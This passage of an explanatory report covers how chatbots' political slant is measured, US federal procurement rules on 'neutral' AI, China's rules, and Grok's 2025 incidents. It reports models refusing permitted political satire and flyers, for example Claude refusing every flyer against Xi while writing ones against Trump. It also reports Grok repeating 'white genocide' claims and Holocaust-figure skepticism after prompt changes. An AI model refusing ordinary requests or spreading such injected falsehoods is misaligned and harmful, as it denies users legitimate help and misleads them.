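Stray and colleagues chose approval partly because it correlates with trust, and they think the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. Participants who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair, to trust the AI and to say they would use it again. But people's sense of fairness depends heavily on whether they agree with the answer. On average, participants rated a balanced answer as no fairer than one that argued only for their own side. One side's approval is therefore poor evidence of neutrality, and a developer that mostly hears from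 one side could easily mistake agreement for fairness.

Finally, the results cover one country and two sides per issue. The abortion question divided people into those who wanted it legal in all or most cases and those who wanted it illegal in all or most, which puts someone who would ban it after 15 weeks in the same group as someone who would never ban it. Stray and colleagues reply that the definition works for any country and any number of sides, and suggest using opinion data to identify the sides. Under their proposed method, an answer with room for *k* positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. An answer with room for four positions must therefore represent any such group of 25 percent or more. The 5 percent who held the mixed position on gun control would be guaranteed representation only in an answer with room for at least 20 positions.

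## How political slant is measured, and why tests disagree

More than 7,000 people rated answers for the PARETO study. Most tests of political slant cost less to run, and they don't all measure the same thing. Every test needs prompts for the model, a person or program to grade the replies, and a definition of what result counts as no slant. Two tests that differ on all three can both be sound and still rank the same chatbots differently.

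### Questionnaires

One approach is to give the model a quiz written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, a website whose questions have hardly changed since 2001. Respondents rate 62 propositions on a four-option scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A fixed formula converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, with zero at the centre. One score runs from left to right on economics, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Studies have repeatedly placed chatbots in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

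Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, checked how much that result depends on the way researchers give the test. They used eight open models from the Gemma and Qwen families and sampled 300 configurations, varying the language, the wording of the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options, among other things. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language, the answer format and letting a model reason in free text before it chose all significantly affected the coordinates. The results of a study that used only one wording may therefore reflect that wording as much as the model.

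A score at the centre of the map also doesn't reliably indicate moderate views. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the website's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Random answers average out at the centre, so a small model that barely follows the questions can look moderate, as can a model whose strong views on both sides cancel out. Scores from single runs of random answers would have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis, so guessing could easily produce a score of −2.

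Quizzes that force a choice also encourage models to take sides. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models on 24 mostly international issues, often offering just two answers, such as Russia or Ukraine. The models almost always took a side. In disputes between countries with different languages, they tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used.

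A model's quiz position may also be a poor guide to how it performs other tasks. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found no significant link between models' questionnaire positions and the errors they made when classifying text. Quizzes are more useful for tracking change, if their wording stays the same. Brookings gave them to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

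### Readers as judges

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured slant as the public perceives it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the anonymised answers head to head. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives the total as 180,126 evaluations. A score of zero means that readers, on balance, see an answer as leaning neither way.

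*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Readers saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. They rated xAI's models the second most slanted, although the company advertises unbiased output, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. Its answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted.

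Human readers can notice an answer's tone and what it leaves out, which a multiple-choice quiz doesn't measure. But what counts as neutral then depends on who the readers are. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so a sample with more Republicans would have reported a stronger slant. An answer about public health insurance that Americans call neutral might strike Swedes as right-wing.

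### Tests that companies run on their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

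Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 (no fault found) to 1. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors.

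OpenAI says that even its reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero, so part of every score reflects the strictness of the rubric. A 30 percent cut from 0.107 gives about 0.075. If, hypothetically, a reference answer scored 0.05, only 0.057 of the original score would be avoidable bias. The cut would have removed more than half of that, so "30 percent" would understate the improvement.

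The overall score also doesn't show whether a chatbot leans left or right. A chatbot that volunteered left-wing opinions half the time and right-wing ones the other half would score badly, yet could land in the middle of the Political Compass. To check for a lean, OpenAI compared its models' responses to the different versions of each prompt. Strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

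OpenAI estimates from real traffic that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 is about politics, up to 1 percent of political answers could be biased, and if it is one in 1,000, up to 10 percent could be. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely send politically slanted queries.

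Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of matching requests, such as one for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. The test had 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A pair passes if the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a score of 100 percent means no slant by this measure. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6, almost the same as a few months earlier, and gives no new figures for competitors.

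Anthropic's test measures even-handedness, so a model can pass it by writing two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic counted separately how often the replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, but in only 46 percent of its replies. The comparison between companies was also uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably affect the result.

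### When the grader comes from the same company

In both tests, the company used its own model to grade its own product. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked its grades against those of other graders. Its grades matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5 92 percent of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time.

The graders' 92 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks because most pairs passed. The six models' scores average about 90 percent, and two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The real graders agreed more often than that, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, since both may have learned to make the same mistakes.

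The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic explains in an appendix on a sample of 250 prompts that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said the issue was complex and never did the task, while Claude failed such pairs. Claude's standard seems closer to what even-handedness means, but Llama's low score depended partly on the choice of grader.

Claude ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above itself, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. The more serious problem is that each company also chose the definition and the prompts, and trains its models towards the same goal. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Scores on such a test can improve faster than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so competitors and critics can at least rerun or change its test.

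### Three independent tests from 2026

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. By this measure, an answer has no slant if it presents both sides. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", had a left-only share of 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 percent of the time.

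These percentages are consistent with 30 answers per model. If each model did give 30, Claude and Grok differed by only one answer, which is too little to rank them. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 24 answers against 2, is far too large to be chance.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from Sweden. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. They wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each request and sent all of them to six models. Of the 148,302 requests, 146,350 produced usable text. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as a refusal or placed it on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers have prepared 540 texts for a human check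 of these labels but have not finished the check.

GPT looked the most balanced. On 77 of the 107 issues, at least half of its replies to neutral requests were neutral or ambivalent, compared with 43 issues for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. On 50 issues, most of Grok's replies argued only in favour of the proposal. Favouring the proposals is not in itself a slant to either side, because they included both a wealth tax and lower income tax. The "neutral" requests also weren't always neutral. One of the paper's examples asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that writes one is doing what the user asked.

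Grok's slant is visible on individual issues. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.46, while the others averaged +0.83. It was also more favourable than the others to deporting foreigners for minor offences, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children.

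Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The small differences are also hard to interpret because the voter guides code each party as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A perfectly neutral model would be 2 points from a party that took a strong stance on everything and only 1 point from a party that always took a mild one, so it would appear to favour the milder party even though it was neutral.

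The third test, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), was published in July by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. It covered ten models, including Meta's own Llama. Researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five rarely or never do (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). A model with no slant would refuse equally often for both groups. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the permissive group and 34 percent about the restrictive one, although the researchers sent all the requests from Australia, where those countries' laws don't apply.

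The models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of requests about the permissive group and 59 percent about the restrictive one. It wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping, saying that it couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader". Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, refusing 23 and 24 percent of requests.

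When the Oversight Board asked the models for opinions, the direction of the slant depended on the question. Models that gave a yes-or-no answer were more likely to say users should support the permissive governments, which looks like a slant against the restrictive ones. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, often because protesting there is dangerous. A test with only the second question would have shown a slant in favor of restrictive governments.

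The Oversight Board says the pattern could come from training text, fine-tuning or deliberate restrictions, and that the models' own explanations are not reliable evidence. The test used the underlying models in English with the cloud providers' filters switched off, so it does not reproduce what users of the companies' apps see.

### Why GPT and Grok change places

The table sets the results side by side. A dash means that the test did not include the developer.

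| Developer | Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025: pairs judged even-handed | *Washington Post*, June 2026: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish study, summer 2026: issues with mostly neutral text, out of 107 | Oversight Board, March 2026: refusals, permissive / restrictive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 23% / 24% (GPT-5.2) |
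| Anthropic | 94% (Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 31 (Sonnet 4.6) | 16% / 59% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1% / 30% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 0% / 0% (Grok 4 Fast) |
| DeepSeek | – | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) | 7% / 35% (V3.2) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | – | – | 0% / 30% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

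Most rows test different model versions, which can behave differently, but that can't fully explain why the results disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 94 percent of Anthropic's pairs, but it was far more willing to help critics of some governments than critics of others. Anthropic's pairs were mainly about American politics, and none of the headline scores would reveal a double standard about foreign leaders.

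Grok's results seem to conflict mostly because the tests define slant differently. Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides when each side asks, while the Swedish study used neutral requests to measure what a model writes when nobody has specified a side. The Swedish study also included requests for a particular side, and Grok complied with 93.2 percent of those for a text in favour of a proposal and 97.0 percent of those for a text against. The same version of Grok therefore usually wrote for either side when asked, but differed from the other models when no side was specified.

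Grok also leans in opposite directions on different issues, which its average doesn't show. In the *Post*'s test it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, but on trans rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position, which fits its Swedish results on gender. Chalmers University of Technology, which led the Swedish study, quotes the researcher Moa Johansson linking Grok's results to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That link is plausible, but a study of finished texts can't show who or what caused the results.

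GPT's results are harder to explain. The two tests used different versions, GPT-5.5 and GPT Chat Latest, and OpenAI can attach the second name to a new model at any time. The tests also differed in language, issues and tasks. The *Post* asked American political questions, while the Swedish researchers asked for pieces of writing in Swedish. A model may well give a verdict when asked for one and survey the arguments when asked for a policy brief.

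The difference in country probably explains less of GPT's reversal than one might expect. It matters a lot when comparing models with parties, because a position on taxes that is left of centre in the US can be ordinary in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study of US issues, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. But a text is labelled "neutral or ambivalent" based on whether it argues for one side, regardless of where the national centre lies, so Sweden's more left-wing politics alone can't explain GPT's 77 neutral issues.

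The grading rules may explain more. The Swedish label for neutral text covers descriptive or unclear writing as well as balanced writing. The *Post*'s count depends on what qualifies as presenting a right-leaning argument. The *Post* found such arguments missing from 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, while the reanalysis mentioned in the previous section found them missing from only about a fifth. An answer that gives conservatives two sentences and then sides with liberals can count as balanced under one rule and slanted under another.

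Measuring how much each factor contributes to the difference would require changing one at a time. Grading the *Post*'s answers by the Swedish rules would isolate the effect of the definition. Putting the *Post*'s questions to GPT Chat Latest would isolate the effect of the version, and turning them into essay requests would isolate the effect of the task. So far, the evidence shows only that GPT usually wrote balanced Swedish texts when nobody asked it to take a side, and usually favoured the left when asked American political questions directly. It doesn't support calling GPT balanced or one-sided in general.

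### What a low score leaves out

None of these scores measures accuracy. Suppose a chatbot writes one essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it. The essays are equally long and equally well argued, but both give the federal minimum as $9 an hour instead of $7.25. The pair could pass Anthropic's test, readers might see no slant in either essay, and the *Post*'s method would not flag the pair. Even a grader told to compare the strength of evidence might miss an error that both essays share.

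In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of the answers that four leading chatbots gave to election questions contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An error such as a wrong registration deadline can keep supporters of either party from voting, so it may not affect a measure of slant.

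An accurate answer can also score badly. The Decoder points out that on some of the *Post*'s topics, right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus or with universal human rights. Under the *Post*'s count, a chatbot that presented those positions as equals, which is false balance, would score better than one that left them out and looked one-sided.

The tests also leave out much of how people use chatbots. OpenAI excluded web search, which has brought partisan sites posing as local newspapers into ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic graded single replies, and the Swedish researchers sent each request without any earlier conversation. A model can score well under those conditions and still drift towards a user's views over a long exchange, or repeat a campaign's talking points from a page it finds online.

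## When governments set the standard of neutrality

Since July 2025, US federal agencies have been required to buy only neutral chatbots. Because tests of slant give conflicting results, a company could lose a contract over a standard with no agreed way to measure it. The rule covers only government purchases, so it doesn't limit how partisan a chatbot sold to the public can be.

### From presidential order to contract terms

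President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, agency heads may buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily access them.

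On 11 December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It directs agencies to require compliance with the principles in every new contract to buy a language model, and to add the requirement to existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

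The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote its own clause. It published drafts in March and June 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, and other products in which a language model is a material feature, when the government buys them and government data passes through them. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its own regulations, so it remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

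The Pentagon followed a day later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy. Tenaglia reminded buyers that they must comply with the White House directives and supplied three templates, which each part of the department can adapt. One helps the office that needs the software choose what vendors must disclose, and the other two contain wording for solicitations and contracts. The templates are meant to "document, solicit, and enforce" the Unbiased AI Principles, while GSA had just removed most mentions of those principles from its own clause. A company may therefore have to accept different neutrality terms for the same chatbot.

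### What vendors disclose, and what failure costs

Suppose the Department of Labor wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about pay. Under M-26-04, the department must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a model card or similar summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

These are mostly documents that developers write anyway. A vendor could supply all four for a chatbot that argues much better for a higher minimum wage than against it. The department would be more likely to find the problem through a second, optional list, which includes system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, training done abroad, and the vendor's own bias test results, such as those from paired prompts on political topics. Vought suggests that public-facing chatbots may need this extra documentation,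 but he sets no minimum score for models. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers that training produces).

Agencies must also give their staff a process for reporting outputs that break the principles, and vendors need only provide a general inbox for these reports. Reporting may work for a single outrageous reply, but an employee who reads one mildly one-sided answer about wages can't tell whether the chatbot's other answers lean the same way.

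The order requires contracts to give a vendor that breaks the rule "a reasonable period to cure" the problem, after which the agency may terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. M-26-04 limits termination for default to vendors that refuse to take corrective action. The final GSA clause caps the decommissioning charge at 25 percent of the value of the affected order, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the Labor Department's order were worth $2 million and removing the chatbot cost $700,000, the vendor would owe at most $500,000.

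### What "intentionally" leaves out

The order bans only judgments that developers encode intentionally, but some political slant is unintended. Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning preference in reward models trained only on facts. Nobody had deliberately encoded that preference, so a developer whose chatbot inherited it would not have broken the ban. The order also says that models shall be neutral tools that do not "manipulate" responses. This could be read to cover unintended slant, but "manipulate" also suggests intent.

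Written rules, by contrast, are always intentional. OpenAI deliberately tells its models to answer clearly that slavery is wrong, which is a moral judgment. Presumably no agency would object, but the order doesn't define "ideological", so the company has to rely on officials to agree that this judgment isn't ideological.

The exemption for judgments that the user prompts is sensible. An official preparing for a hearing may need the strongest case against a wage increase, and a chatbot that writes it on request isn't imposing a view. The exemption for judgments that users can readily see is more surprising. The order told the budget office to let vendors comply by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt. Under a literal reading, a vendor could instruct its chatbot to favour a higher minimum wage, publish the instruction and satisfy the ban, although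 an agency could still object that such a chatbot isn't a "nonpartisan tool". Disclosure lets buyers choose, but it doesn't cancel the effect of a bias, and members of the public who ask the Labor Department's chatbot about wages didn't choose it.

### Whether the order takes a side

The Federal Register text gives three examples of bias. One model produced pictures that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

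All three of these are easy to fault on neutral grounds. The first is inaccurate, and the second treats matching requests differently. OpenAI's rules use almost the same case as the third to show where a balanced answer would be absurd. But they are all errors that conservatives complain about, and the only ideology the order names is one that Trump's opponents are more likely to support. At the signing, Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

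One defence is that the examples lean one way because the chatbots do, as readers from both parties judged in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The words "such as" also show that the examples are not exhaustive, so the ban would cover a chatbot built to promote conservative dogmas.

This defence doesn't work for the order's description of DEI, which lists the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism alongside distorting facts and discriminating by race or sex. Whether systemic racism explains part of the pay gap between black and white Americans is partly a factual question, on which researchers disagree. A chatbot that mentions it among several explanations is reporting that debate. Treating the mention as bias takes a side in the debate, and could conflict with the order's demand for scientific inquiry. The passage is in the statement of purpose, not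 the two principles, which limits its legal force, but an official deciding what counts as a dogma will probably look there for guidance.

M-26-04 later restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the clause, named DEI again and left out the exemption for judgments that users prompt or can see. Taken literally, that draft would have barred contractors from deliberately building a chatbot that argues a partisan case on request. GSA dropped the reference to DEI in June.

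### The case for the rule

Taxpayers of every party pay for federal software, and they have no alternative to an agency such as the Labor Department. The philosophical case for neutrality is also stronger for a government chatbot than for a company's product. Patten's argument is about governments, and a chatbot on an agency's website answers on the government's behalf. If it nudged people towards one party's wage policy, the state would be using public money to influence the voters who are supposed to control it.

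The order is also milder than a general law would be. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, and it allows vendors different ways to comply. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The truth-seeking principle would be a reasonable requirement even if nobody cared about slant, since an agency needs a chatbot that is accurate and notes when studies conflict.

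The rule's effect on trust is less certain. People who distrust the administration may trust a chatbot less after learning that it passed the administration's test for ideology. The rule could win trust across parties, but only if officials showed in applying it that they fault right-leaning answers as readily as left-leaning ones.

### Objections, and what GSA changed

GSA rewrote the neutrality terms twice after public comment, and not always in the vendors' favour.

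| Version | Ideological content | Contractor's duty | Charge after termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as" DEI; no intentional partisan judgments | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Reasonable decommissioning costs |
| June 2026 draft | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" | "Ensure" compliance | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer |
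| Final clause, October 2026 | No explicit ban; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June draft was the strictest. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a breach by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices. The draft also listed ways bias might enter, including training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieved documents. However, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the draft required written notice and time to cure before a termination for cause.

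GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many contractors resell or build on models they didn't make, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes one trade group telling GSA that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold platform providers to the rule for models they don't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia worried instead that duties would fall on publishers of free models who never see government data and couldn't comply. These companies have an obvious interest in lighter terms, but their point about control is sound, because a reseller can add a system prompt and a filter but can't change what a model learned in pretraining.

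The final clause addresses part of this complaint. Its duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and contractors must make "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors. Contractors must also make reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective when users ask for facts or analysis, but they do not have to guarantee it. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomes the changes, which she thinks show that the neutrality requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles.

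The standard is still vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Suppose someone asks the Labor Department's chatbot for the federal minimum wage, and it replies that it is $7.25 and has not risen since 2009. The second fact is true but unsolicited. One official might consider it useful context, and another might consider it an argument for an increase. The phrase also replaces the order's standard of intent with one about output, since a model can produce such content without anyone intending it.

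Vendors may not be able to find out in advance how the government will judge them. Under the March draft, GSA could test a system with its own benchmarks at any time and never disclose them. The June draft required GSA to disclose them only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for vendors to train their models to pass. But OpenAI's models have looked balanced on one published test and one-sided on another, so the choice of benchmark could decide whether a vendor passes.

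An official could also use the clause to press a company for friendlier answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the final wording leaves "a little bit of room" for this, though less than the drafts did. In one respect it leaves more, because it allows the government to suspend a model "at any time", while the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor fixed performance problems. A threat to suspend might never become public. Since a company may prefer to maintain one model for all its customers, a change made to please an agency could alter everyone's answers.

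Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* finds a tension between neutrality and truthfulness in the March draft. The final clause keeps the duty of accuracy but drops the explicit ban on ideological judgments, which gives vendors a better defence when an accurate answer looks partisan.

### No known enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an agency suspending or terminating a contract, or charging a vendor, for breaking the neutrality rule. The GSA clause is only seven weeks old, but agencies were told a year ago to put the principles in new contracts. Vendors may be complying, agencies may not be checking, or they may be settling complaints privately.

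GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programs in early 2026 over a different dispute. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the removal came after the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had objected to letting the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The case shows that the administration will drop a major AI company over contract terms, but it doesn't show that the administration has dropped one over political slant.

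### China's openly stated values

China's rules openly favor one political outlook. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

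The Chinese rules reach much further than the American ones. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whoever pays for them, so a developer that rejects the official values can't lawfully offer its chatbot there. An American developer that rejects the order loses federal sales but can keep its other customers. China's regulator also softened its draft after public comments in 2023, though it kept the socialist values, so public consultation doesn't distinguish the two systems.

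The American rule isn't necessarily neutral. A government can favour its own side by naming the values it wants, or by promising neutrality and letting officials decide which answers are ideological. The Chinese method is far more restrictive, but it at least makes clear whose values developers must follow. The resemblance doesn't make the American rule Chinese-style censorship, because people can still criticise the order in public, and chatbots the government hasn't bought can still produce the same criticism.

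American officials recognise that another government's rules can shape a model. M-26-04 lets agencies ask vendors about any changes made to comply with regulation by a government other than the US federal one, which covers American states as well as China. Researchers could test whether Washington's own rules also shape models by sending identical political prompts to a model's federal and commercial versions, and to the versions released before and after a vendor signed the clause.

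## Grok in 2025: harmful posts after changes to its instructions

Grok has an app and an account on X. When a user tags the account in a post, it replies publicly, so anyone reading the thread can see a bad answer. In May and July 2025, the account published offensive replies for hours, each time after a change to its instructions.

xAI had already had a warning that February. Users found that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a recruit from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the change and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. In a post that he later deleted, which Willison reproduces in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin added that the employee had not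 asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open, and users did catch the line. But it also showed that one employee could change the answers everyone received without a colleague's approval.

### "White genocide" in May

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One of them was a baseball podcaster who wanted statistics on a Baltimore Orioles player, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). "White genocide" refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised such killings, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article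 for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

One reply that Czopek quotes called the matter "highly debated" without endorsing the claim. It cited groups that report high murder rates and added that South African courts had called the story "imagined". This is false balance, and it was also irrelevant, because the user had asked only about a pitcher's pay.

xAI gave its explanation the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply account's prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal policies and core values. The explanation fits the symptoms, because an instruction in the system prompt accompanies every question, even one about baseball.

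xAI did not disclose the wording of the change or who made it. Musk was promoting the same claim about South Africa at the time, which naturally raised suspicions, but it isn't evidence that he ordered the change. An employee who agreed with Musk, or one who wanted to embarrass him, could have produced the same replies.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three measures the company promised. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, since whoever made this change had bypassed the existing process. It would also set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

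The same week, Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder (2025) noted at the time that xAI had not clarified whether this reply came from the same prompt change.

### From an "improved" Grok to an apology

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said that xAI would retrain it. He asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, meaning ones that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that the suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions. Some users offered Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). It is unknown whether any of these suggestions went into Grok's training.

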